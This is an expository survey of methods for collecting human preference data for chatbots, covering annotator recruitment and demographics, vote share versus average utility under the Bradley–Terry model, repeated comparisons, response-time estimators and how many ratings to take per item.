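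*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more searching test. An AI model wrote short dilemmas based on statements about behaviour. Three annotators per dilemma checked whether it fitted its statement, and a single objection was enough to reject it. They rejected 8% of the ordinary dilemmas. The researchers then secretly paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the annotators rejected 87. The other 13 turned out to fit their new statements by chance. Careless annotators could not have told the two sets apart so well.

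Both results are encouraging for well-run projects, although neither test would necessarily catch someone who had a chatbot do the work. The tests also measure attention, not representativeness. In 2019 Snowberg and Yariv repeated their survey on MTurk with half the pay and with attention checks, and 212 of 1,264 respondents failed at least one check. Neither excluding them nor halving the pay changed the averages much. Screening can therefore reduce noise in a sample without making it more representative.

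### How much the people change the result

Economic games show that groups can differ, but not that chatbots trained on different groups' feedback would differ. PRISM offers more direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues recruited through 33 separate national studies outside Britain and the United States, so that the countries with the most active Prolific workers would not dominate. Participants rated answers from 21 models in late 2023, and the researchers ranked the models by different people's ratings.

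The ranking of models in PRISM depended on which participants were counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven in Africa. The topic also mattered, since some models did well on controversial subjects and poorly on everyday ones. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to votes from Arena's users, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM. Arena's self-selected users may have different tastes, but they also ask about different things, including much more programming, so recruitment can't explain the whole gap.

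If ten models have nearly equal scores, a slight change in opinion can move one of them several places in the ranking. Samples of 100 people gave such noisy results that almost any of the ten best models could come first. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how much worse off people would be with a poorly chosen model. In a simulation, a small group of participants picked its favourite model, and everyone else had to use it.

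Larger groups usually made better choices for the population as a whole. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the whole American sample than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than mixed groups by the average of the whole sample, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. The most popular model among Americans won only 45% of the times it was compared with up to three others, so no choice of annotators would have produced a model that suited everybody.

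Rastogi and colleagues designed their image dataset, DIVE, to compare groups in more detail. They recruited similar numbers of people in each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and collected ratings from 20 to 30 of these combinations for each of 1,000 images. If a Black rater and a White rater judge comparable images, the probability that the Black rater reports more harm is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men it is 0.55, and for the youngest raters compared with the oldest it is 0.503. All these differences are statistically significant, but a person's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate an image.

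Raters' backgrounds matter more when a few people decide whether an image is safe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters judging 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotypes. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images, about 6% of the set, that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Combinations of traits also revealed patterns that single traits hid. Young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with other people, while young raters in general showed little such difference.

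Other evidence points to very small differences between demographic groups. Taubenfeld and colleagues had 550 people choose the better of two courses of action in 2,262 everyday situations, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. On each of the four traits studied, sizeable groups by age, gender or nationality differed by no more than six percentage points.

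In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through Prolific to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made the models' answers 3.5 points less toxic. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised a score for emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

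Recruitment changed what the models learned only slightly. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points from the untrained models' level, while replacing each set of ratings with the majority view reduced it by only 16. The direction of the group effects also needs careful interpretation, because an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers. "More emotionally aware" means only that GPT-4o mini gave a higher score. Black participants, who had themselves given higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants had, might not agree.

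### When demographics matter

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over hundreds of situations for each trait. Two groups could both choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but disagree about which situations call for empathy, and the averages would hide this. Nearly all their annotators were also from the United States and Britain, so the study left out most of the cultural differences that PRISM could detect. Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that had divided earlier raters, so DIVE shows how groups differ over contested images and would overstate how much they differ over ordinary ones.

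How well demographic traits predict people's ratings also depends on what they are rating. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested this in five datasets. The link was weak for the safety of chatbot conversations and stronger for politeness, offensiveness, toxicity and the way doctors talk to patients. Race was the best predictor for politeness, and age for the other three. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover very different numbers of groups, but it fits the results from DIVE, where groups differed most over images that might be biased against some of them.

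A small difference between groups can still decide the outcome when opinion is almost evenly split. If 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer answer A, a developer who follows the majority will train opposite behaviour depending on which group they recruit. At 92% and 88%, the same four-point difference changes almost nothing. People collecting feedback therefore have most reason to worry about who takes part when the questions are divisive or concern the treatment of particular groups, or when the target population includes countries and cultures that the platform barely reaches. An attentive sample from almost anywhere will probably do for judging which of two explanations of a recipe is clearer.

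### Why demographic balance is not balance in values

Collectors often try to make a sample representative by matching it to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. This works only if people in the sample share the relevant values with people outside it who have the same traits. That assumption can fail badly. In their appendix, Snowberg and Yariv reweighted the Caltech students to match the representative sample, first by gender and then by race. The students' average gift to a stranger was 14 tokens before reweighting, 14 after reweighting by gender and 16 after reweighting by race, compared with 39 in the representative sample.

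On one gamble, the students put 143 of 200 tokens into a risky project, while the representative sample put in 95. Reweighting the students by race widened the gap, raising their figure to 155. Students of every race shared whatever made Caltech students unusual, such as their education or their skill at reasoning.

Paid platforms may have the same problem in a milder form. In Snowberg and Yariv's survey, 74% of the MTurk workers were White, close to the 71% in the representative sample. But 1% of the workers were 65 or older, compared with 13% of the representative sample, and half were single, compared with a third. A collector could also correct for age and marital status, but the older and married people in the sample would still be the kind who do small online jobs for money. Community Alignment's balanced samples have the same limit.

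People within a group also disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups they compared. With this much disagreement, ten women cannot represent women in general, and a panel with the right number of people from each group may still have unusual members from every group.

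Equal group sizes can also mislead anyone who takes the sample for a cross-section of the public. DIVE gives each of its 30 groups about the same weight, which is ideal for comparing them. But a fifth of its sample is East Asian and another fifth is South Asian, so its overall average does not represent the population of the United States or anywhere else.

Anyone collecting feedback who wants a balance of values has to recruit people partly by their values. Political outlook is one possible criterion, but answers to a few questions close to the subject would be better, provided that a good survey shows how the target population answers them. Recruiting enough people with each outlook can be hard. Ali and colleagues tried to balance their sample across the political spectrum but still ended up with too few conservatives.

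## Choosing how many judgments to take from each person

With money for 15,000 judgments, a collector could ask 15,000 people for one each or 750 people for 20 each. The first plan usually gives a more precise estimate of how many people prefer an answer, because judgments from the same person tend to be similar (the design effect). But one vote per person cannot show how strongly anyone prefers an answer, and people sometimes value the losing answer more on average.

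### When the vote and the average disagree

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A by one point on the Bradley–Terry model's scale, and 30% prefer answer B by three. Let L be a person's preference for A in points, and let σ(L) be the model's probability that this person chooses A.

| Group | Share of users | L | σ(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
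| Average over all users | | −0.2 | 52.6% |

A wins 52.6% of the votes, because 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 is 0.526. Yet population-average utility favours B, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 is −0.2. Nobody in this example misreported a preference, and the sample can be random. Asking more people only makes the collector surer of A. With about 1,500 voters, A's lead would typically be twice its standard error, and with a million there would be no doubt that A had the majority.

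The votes estimate E[σ(L)], the average chance of choosing A, while the collector wanted E[L], the average strength of preference. The two can favor different options because σ flattens out. A preference of L = 3 is three times as strong as one of L = 1, but it moves a person's chance of choosing A only about twice as far from 50% (45 percentage points instead of 23). Votes therefore give too little weight to strong preferences, which matters most when a minority feels more strongly than the majority.

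### What anonymous votes cannot settle

If everyone in a second population prefers A by about 0.1 points, A again wins 52.6% of the votes, but this time A also has the higher average utility. When each person casts one anonymous vote, the two populations produce the same data, so no analysis can tell them apart.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem is general. Whenever there are at least two answers and two types of people, nobody can learn how the answers rank by average utility from preference data that carry no information about the annotators. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and any other model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with the strength of preference.

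How bad the resulting choice can be is the subject of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They put each person's utility for an answer between 0 and 1, and multiply it by a number β to get Bradley–Terry points. With β at 5, someone who gets full value from one answer and none from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. They then compare the best achievable average utility with the average utility of whatever a voting rule selects, and call the worst-case ratio the rule's *distortion*. If each person makes one comparison and many answers compete, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

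(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, so the best answer may be worth two and a half times as much to people as the one selected. In the population behind this result, a small minority gets full value from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a little value from every answer except the special one. Gölz and colleagues set the sizes of the groups so that every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The votes then look like coin tosses, so a rule can only guess which answer is special.

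Collecting a second comparison from each person makes it possible to get around this limit, because a voting rule could then use patterns in each person's choices. But the limit still applies to any rule that never favours an answer that loses its vote against every rival, and most respected voting rules fit that description. To maximize average utility, a developer would therefore need to link each person's judgments and be willing to sometimes pick an answer that a majority rejects in every pairing.

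Shirali and colleagues show that two judgments known to come from the same person are enough to estimate how much the strength of preference varies between people, and to partially correct direct preference optimization for that variation. Recording an anonymous annotator number with each judgment makes this possible. It can't be done with Anthropic's HH data, which don't show who made which choice.

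### Why reward models rank answers by their win rate

Standard training produces a ranking without detecting any of this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that it ranks answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. When one set of Bradley–Terry scores is fitted to everybody's choices, the fitting stops once the number of wins the scores predict for each answer equals the number it really had. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, so it must also have won a larger share of its comparisons.

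The result holds when there is plenty of data, the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, and the mix of pairs is even. Strength of preference then affects the ranking only through the win rates, where σ has already compressed it.

Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally large groups.

| Value of each summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
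| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but they win 50.3% of the votes against short ones and 50.3% against long ones. Training on the votes would therefore favour medium summaries, which nobody strongly wants. Direct preference optimization follows the same ranking, so training without a separate reward model would not change this result.

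Some methods use single votes better than others. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any alternative way of answering, instead of maximizing one score per answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit given above, the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whereas RLHF's distortion can be much higher. They also point out that Arena ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry fit, so the top model may be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

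### The case for counting votes

Average utility is not automatically the better target. In the example with A and B, the only evidence that the minority feels three times as strongly is that it chooses B so consistently, and people can be consistent without caring more. Suppose everyone gains one unit from getting their preferred answer, but the 30% read more carefully and so rarely pick the wrong one. Their choices would look the same, yet average utility would favour A by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Gölz and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming the same β for everyone. The collector cannot confirm that assumption from choices alone, however many are recorded.

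With vote share, each person counts once, so nobody has to decide whether one person's three points equal another's. Vote share also indicates how likely a randomly chosen user is to prefer A, which may be all a developer needs to know when choosing between two writing styles. Counting votes limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating, although Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can still sometimes gain by misreporting which answer they prefer.

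Shirali and colleagues favour the average, partly because of the limits of comparison data. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between values, so adding ten points to the value one person gives every answer would leave the data unchanged. It wouldn't affect which answer has the highest average, but it could easily change the result of a rule such as "choose the answer that is best for the worst-off person", which depends on who is worst off. Even so, they call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that choice probabilities may be the right objective where it is doubtful that people have stable utilities.

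The strongest reason to look beyond vote share is that people can lose a lot when they are outvoted. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students, mostly from high-income families, with college admissions. Most users say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

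Vote share is a sensible target for tone, layout and other matters of taste, where losing the vote does little harm. When a poor answer could harm one group far more than a good one would help another, whoever collects the judgments needs some evidence of how much each group could gain or lose.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated comparisons can provide such evidence. If someone compares A and B on the same task many times, the share of times they choose A gives their own σ(L), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it back to L. The collector can then average preference strengths instead of votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats this takes.

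Suppose a person compares the answers d times and chooses A in W of them. The obvious estimate of L is log(W / (d − W)), but it is infinite if they choose the same answer every time. Capping the estimate at the strongest preference considered possible keeps it finite but creates a bias, because chance can only pull the estimate down for people whose true preference is at the cap. This bias shrinks only as 1/√d. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the collector wants to detect, d has to grow as 1/Δ².

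One of Aiyer and Shao's better estimators replaces the logarithms with *harmonic numbers*. The harmonic number H_k is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/k, with H_0 equal to zero. The estimate is

H_W − H_(d−W)

For someone who chooses A in six comparisons out of eight, this is 2.45 − 1.5, or 0.95. For someone who chooses A all eight times it is 2.72, which is large but finite. If p is the person's true chance of choosing A, the average value of the estimate is

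(p − (1 − p)) / 1 + (p² − (1 − p)²) / 2 + … + (p^d − (1 − p)^d) / d

If the same series continued forever, it would sum to L. The estimator's bias is therefore the sum of the terms after term d, which shrinks exponentially as d grows.

Applied to the example, the estimator gives these results on average:

| Repeats per person | Group preferring A | Group preferring B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
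| 1 | +0.46 | −0.91 | +0.052 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.65 | +0.078 |
| 7 | +0.97 | −2.23 | +0.008 |
| 8 | +0.98 | −2.32 | −0.010 |
| 20 | +1.00 | −2.78 | −0.134 |
| No limit | +1 | −3 | −0.2 |

The expected result still has the wrong sign with seven repeats per person, but has the right sign with eight. The first few repeats make the error worse because they reveal mild preferences sooner than strong ones. Someone with a three-point preference for B has a 68% chance of choosing B all eight times, and those eight choices look the same whether the preference is three points or six.

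Eight repeats per person would still be a poor plan, because the expected result of −0.010 is tiny compared with the differences between people. The collector would need about 116,000 people, and over 900,000 judgments, for the result to typically be twice its standard error. With 20 repeats, about 750 people would be enough, which is the second way of dividing the 15,000 judgments. The vote share would then be less precise, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.4.

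Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. Halving Δ still roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because repeats remove the bias but not the chance error.

Aiyer and Shao also prove that any method needs at least this many repeats in the worst case, up to a constant factor. From d comparisons per person, a collector can learn only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. They construct two populations that have the same values for all of these averages but differ in which answer has the higher average utility.

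A randomized version of the method, named after Russian roulette, avoids asking everyone for the worst-case number of comparisons. It draws a random number of comparisons for each person, usually a small one. A person's score depends on their opening run of identical choices. If A wins the first three comparisons and loses the fourth, the score is built from 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The method divides each term by the chance that the draw would allow that many comparisons, so the few people with long sequences compensate for the many whose sequences were cut short. The maximum number of comparisons still grows as log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant as Δ shrinks. In one set of simulations with five AI models, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24.

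That constant depends on how strong preferences can be. If the method had no maximum number of comparisons, and each comparison had the same chance of being followed by another, that chance would have to be at least 95% in the example to keep the variance of the estimate finite. The collector would then need an average of about 21 comparisons per person, which is no fewer than the 20 in the table.

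### When people remember their first answer

All of these results assume that a person's repeated choices between the same two answers are independent. People who have just compared two answers will remember which one they chose, and may choose it again to be consistent or to save effort. Gölz and colleagues do not assume independence, and note that a person's repeated choices could be perfectly correlated.

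If people remembered their first choice perfectly and stuck to it, asking them again would make the estimate worse. If everyone in the example gave the same answer all eight times, the estimator would score each person at either +2.72 or −2.72. With 52.6% of people on the positive side, the average would be +0.14, a larger error in favour of A than a single vote per person gives. The collector would have no obvious sign that seven of each person's eight judgments were copies.

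Leaving a few days between repeats, or mixing them with other tasks, should weaken the effect. Showing fresh answers from the same two models would weaken it further, although the person would be comparing different texts. Both approaches take time and reduce people's goodwill, which is partly why response times are an appealing substitute for repeats.

Existing mass ratings are very different from this design. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset that Arena collected up to January 2024, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. Few of those votes would be repeats in the required sense, since people visit the site to ask new questions and see different pairs of models.

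Asking each person to judge the same pair twice is still worthwhile. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes cannot separate lasting disagreement between people from wavering within each person, or from forced choices by people with no preference. Two independent judgments of the same pair by the same person do reveal the lasting disagreement. In the example, two different people would disagree about 50% of the time, while one person asked twice would contradict themselves about 30% of the time. If everyone had the same slight leaning towards A, both figures would be 50%.

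The gap of 20 percentage points shows that the close vote hides a real division, but not which answer has the higher average utility. Memory would distort this test too, by making people look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data. Their design needs few extra judgments, however, because it relies mainly on single votes and collects repeats only on a small calibration subset.

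### More items or more people per item

Money spent on repeat judgments can't be spent on more items or on more people to judge each item. An item might be a prompt with two answers, or a single conversation that people rate for safety. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

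For estimating an overall average, a little algebra favours the thousand people. Suppose the collector buys T ratings and has K different people rate each item, with new people for every item. If the true scores of items have variance v, and ratings of the same item have variance w, the variance of the overall average is

(K × v + w) / T

This rises with K, so one rating per item is always best. Rating a new item provides information about both items and people, while rating an old item again provides information about that item.

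Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion from data on machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 systems for Chinese, with three translators for each document. The researchers drew many small simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often two studies ranked the systems consistently. Studies with one rating per translation were more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

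How the researchers assigned translations to raters mattered even more. Compared with unrestricted assignment, the results for German were about twice as likely to replicate when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. This cancels out each translator's strictness when comparing systems. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that they had at most three ratings per item.

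More recent advice instead favors more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few to compare two models reliably, and that up to 100 could be better for the same total budget. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, showed how much the best number of ratings per item depends on what the collector measures. They fitted a simulator to existing datasets and generated ratings for two imaginary models, one that answered exactly as the human population would and one with some noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest budget that would reliably show which was which.

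| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Many items with one or two ratings each are usually best for checking whether a model agrees with most people. There were exceptions, such as a question with 12 possible labels about job-related tweets, where the majority label needed 100 ratings per item. Checking whether a model reproduces the range of opinion takes many ratings of each item, because the collector has to see that range.

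The figures in the right-hand column do not transfer directly to real models. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers about eight items. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model is worse in the same way on every item. Real models fail on particular kinds of prompt, and eight prompts would miss most of those kinds. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not test their recommendations on newly collected data.

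### Counting people as well as ratings

These simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a new person, so they left out the design effect. Pandita, Welty and colleagues accounted for it in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They built simulated datasets by resampling real ratings from DICES, in which the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. In one version they drew raters separately for each conversation, and in the other they drew one group of raters and used it for every conversation.

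When they kept the group together, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two measures of how well a model matched the spread of opinion. The optimum may be higher, because 100 was the most they tried. For the toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the best number on one of these measures rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed doubled from 500 to 1,000.

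When a fixed group of people rates every item, adding items averages out the peculiarities of the items but not those of the group. If people differ in overall strictness by as much as the items differ from one another, the best use of 1,000 ratings from a fixed group is to have about 32 people rate the same 32 items. A collector who can recruit a new person for every rating doesn't have to choose between more people and more items, which is the one major advantage of mass ratings here.

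The exact numbers are less certain than the direction of the effect. For matching the majority label on DICES, the best number of raters was 1 in the 2025 simulation but 40 in the 2026 study, whether or not the group stayed together. The later study resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted formula, and that change alone may explain the difference.

Most of this research is about testing models rather than training them. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2014), who advised collecting one response for each of many items. A reward model learns from many examples, so errors on single items partly cancel, and new prompts provide data on situations it would otherwise have to extrapolate to. This is good advice for a developer who wants the reward model to predict vote share. A developer who also wants to know where people disagree needs dozens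 of people to judge some of the same pairs, and one who wants to know how strongly they disagree has to ask some of those people again.

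## Choosing what to record besides the choice

A vote for one answer doesn't show how much the annotator cares, and an annotator who votes again on the same pair may just repeat the first vote. Collectors can try to learn more by recording something else along with the choice. Software can log how long the choice took without any extra work for the annotator. Asking how strong the preference is, or how much money the better answer would be worth, takes a little longer. Written reasons take longer still, eye tracking needs a camera and a calibration step, and an interview can last two hours.

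Response time is the easiest of these signals to record. The mathematical case for using it is strong, but so far there is little evidence for it from people comparing chatbot answers.

### Why a quick choice may mean a strong preference

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decisions in psychology and neuroscience, treats a choice as a running tally of evidence. When someone compares answers A and B, the tally starts at zero. Impressions favouring A raise it and those favouring B lower it. The tally follows a steady trend plus random noise. The trend, called the drift v, is the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The person chooses A if the tally reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first, and the response time is how long the tally takes to reach either boundary.

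A strong preference makes the drift steeper, so the tally reaches a boundary sooner and rarely ends at the wrong one. The chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2bv as the difference in points. The average response time is

(b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For someone with no preference, the average is b². The table shows what this implies if such a person takes 10 seconds.

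| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% for either | 10 seconds |
| 1 point | 73.1% | 9.2 seconds |
| 3 points | 95.3% | 6.0 seconds |
| 6 points | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |

The choices barely change between three points and six, but the average response time almost halves. Response times can therefore distinguish between strong preferences that choices hardly separate. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that for simple reward models trained on choices alone, the error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences. Adding response times makes the error grow far more slowly.

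Sawarni and colleagues start from a formula in which the drift equals the average choice divided by the average time, where choosing A counts as +1, choosing B counts as −1, and the boundary is 1. This works when everyone has the same preferences, as they assume. When people differ, it can go wrong in the same way as a vote, because the average time is always positive and so the ratio always favours whichever answer won more votes. In the earlier example, where 70% of users prefer A by one point and 30% prefer B by three, the ratio would favour A although B has the higher average utility across users.

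### One timed choice per person

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoid this by scoring each choice before averaging. Each choice has a weight that depends on the response time t, and the weight is added if the choice is A and subtracted if it is B. For quick choices, the weight is very close to b/t − 1/b. The exact formula, a ratio of two infinite series, keeps the weight above zero for slow choices too. On the timescale of the table, a choice made after 2 seconds counts as 8 Bradley–Terry points, one made after 5 seconds as 2, one made after 10 seconds as 0.3, and one made after 20 seconds as almost zero.

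Each score is a crude measure of a person's preference, since someone with a mild preference will sometimes answer in two seconds. But the scores are right on average. Under the model, a given person's response time doesn't depend on which answer they choose, so their average score is their average choice multiplied by their average weight. Echenique and colleagues found the only smooth weighting that makes this product equal the person's drift, whatever that drift is.

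In the example, the people who prefer A would score +1 on average and those who prefer B would score −3, giving the correct overall average of −0.2. Nobody has to give a second judgment or reveal who they are. If the collector knew the boundary, about 1,700 people making one choice each would typically give a result twice its standard error. Repeated comparisons needed 750 people and 15,000 judgments to do the same.

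In practice the collector has to estimate the boundary, and the fastest choices make this possible. In a very short time the drift moves the tally hardly at all, so noise has to carry it to the boundary, and a wider boundary makes very fast choices rarer. Echenique and colleagues average exp(−λt) over all the choices. A large λ makes slow choices count for almost nothing, so the size of this average indicates how rare fast choices are. They calculate it at λ and again at 4λ, because comparing the two cancels most of the remaining bias:

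b ≈ (log of the average at λ − log of the average at 4λ) / √(2λ)

The resulting estimate of average utility provably approaches the true value as the number of people grows. Many answers can be compared by describing each one with a list of features and fitting a regression to the scores. With enough data, this selects the answer with the highest average utility, which no method can guarantee from single votes without response times.

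### Tests on simulated and real choices

The researchers first simulated people who followed the model exactly. In one test, everyone compared the same two options. In the other, the options varied in four features, and people differed in how much they cared about each. As the sample grew, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit to the choices levelled off above zero, even though the fit was given the true boundary. The error of the timed estimate kept falling, and was only moderately larger when the boundary also had to be estimated.

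The test on real people used an existing dataset in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward that day and a larger one up to a year later. The researchers first estimated each participant's preferences separately and averaged them. They then sampled up to 5,000 choices without identifying who made them, and tried to recover the direction of that average, meaning how much people cared about the amount compared with the delay. The estimate from choices alone was about 6.5 degrees off, and the one that also used response times was about 3.6 degrees off.

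The response times clearly helped, but the choices alone had come close. The options were also easy to take in, since each consisted of an amount and a delay. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used similarly simple food choices to test whether a small language model could adapt to new people. Each of 42 participants had chosen repeatedly between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 earlier choices from a person it had not trained on, the model predicted that person's next choice with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four earlier choices, response times improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Sun and colleagues warn that response time may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

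### Hurry and reading time

Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary, and so is equally cautious. They acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time, and propose adjustments. Without these, the error can be serious. Suppose everyone cares equally, with 70% preferring A and 30% preferring B, but those who prefer B are in a hurry and stop at half the usual boundary. A wins 62.5% of the votes and has the higher average utility, so an ordinary vote would give the right answer. The timed estimate would count the hurried group's speed as strong feeling and put B ahead, whether it used that group's boundary or everyone else's.

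Reading time is a second problem, because the clock usually starts when the answers appear, but the tally can hardly start before the person has read something. If reading takes 8 seconds and deciding takes 2, the recorded time is 10 seconds, and the score falls from 8 points to 0.3. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this delay as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. If it does, a collector would have to estimate it for every pair of answers, and perhaps for every reader.

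Careless annotators also cause trouble because they tend to be fast. A click made after one second without reading gets a very large weight and distorts the estimate of the boundary. Shuffling the positions of the answers wouldn't remove this noise.

### Response times in MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the best available test on chatbot answers. They designed their method, ResponseRank, to need weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. If someone chose between two answers to one prompt in 4 seconds and between two answers to another in 9, training pushes the scores of the first two answers further apart than the scores of the second two. A slow reader therefore doesn't look indifferent, and the exact relationship between response time and strength of preference doesn't matter. However, ranking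 each annotator's choices separately doesn't show whether one annotator cares more than another.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary reward model with 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers then applied it to MultiPref, whose 227 annotators had compared real chatbot answers, and tested the resulting reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Response time did not help. Annotators' ratings of their preference as "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four people who had judged each pair added 3.0 points, and using it, ResponseRank could match the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs.

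Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's other questions obscured the timing. Besides choosing an answer, annotators said how strong their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justified their judgments. Filling in the form could easily take longer than making the choice. A clear difference between two answers might even give people more to write about, which would make strong preferences take longer to record.

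This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no simpler dataset on which to test it. Differences in reading time could also have produced the result. The researchers sorted the comparisons by length, which should reduce that problem, but texts of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. So timing failed in a dataset badly suited to it, and it has not yet worked in one where people compare chatbot answers of ordinary length.

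Collectors should still log response times, because doing so takes almost no effort and nobody can recover them later. The log should record separately when the answers appear, when the rater chooses, and how long the rater spends on any further questions, which should come after the choice. Until someone shows that response times improve estimates for this kind of text, letting them overturn a vote would be unwise.

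Agreement between annotators worked better, but it requires four judgments per pair and doesn't directly measure how strongly people feel. If everyone has similar preferences, near-unanimity is a sign that the preference is strong. If people differ, agreement also depends on how many people are on each side. The 70% and 30% in the example would look like people who hardly care, because their votes are split. Agreement can therefore help a reward model predict what most people choose, but it doesn't reveal a minority with strong feelings.

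### Asking what a better answer is worth

The small gain from stated strength in MultiPref may partly reflect how ResponseRank used it. A ranking needs both "slight" and "clear" preferences, and the two labels were unevenly distributed. The labels also have a more basic weakness, since one person's "clear" may be another's "slight". They can't sensibly be averaged either, because nobody has defined how much stronger a clear preference is than a slight one.

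Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask raters to name an amount of money instead. Amounts of money can be compared as ratios, unlike ratings, where an answer given a 5 is not five times as good as one given a 1. They point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both votes would be close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

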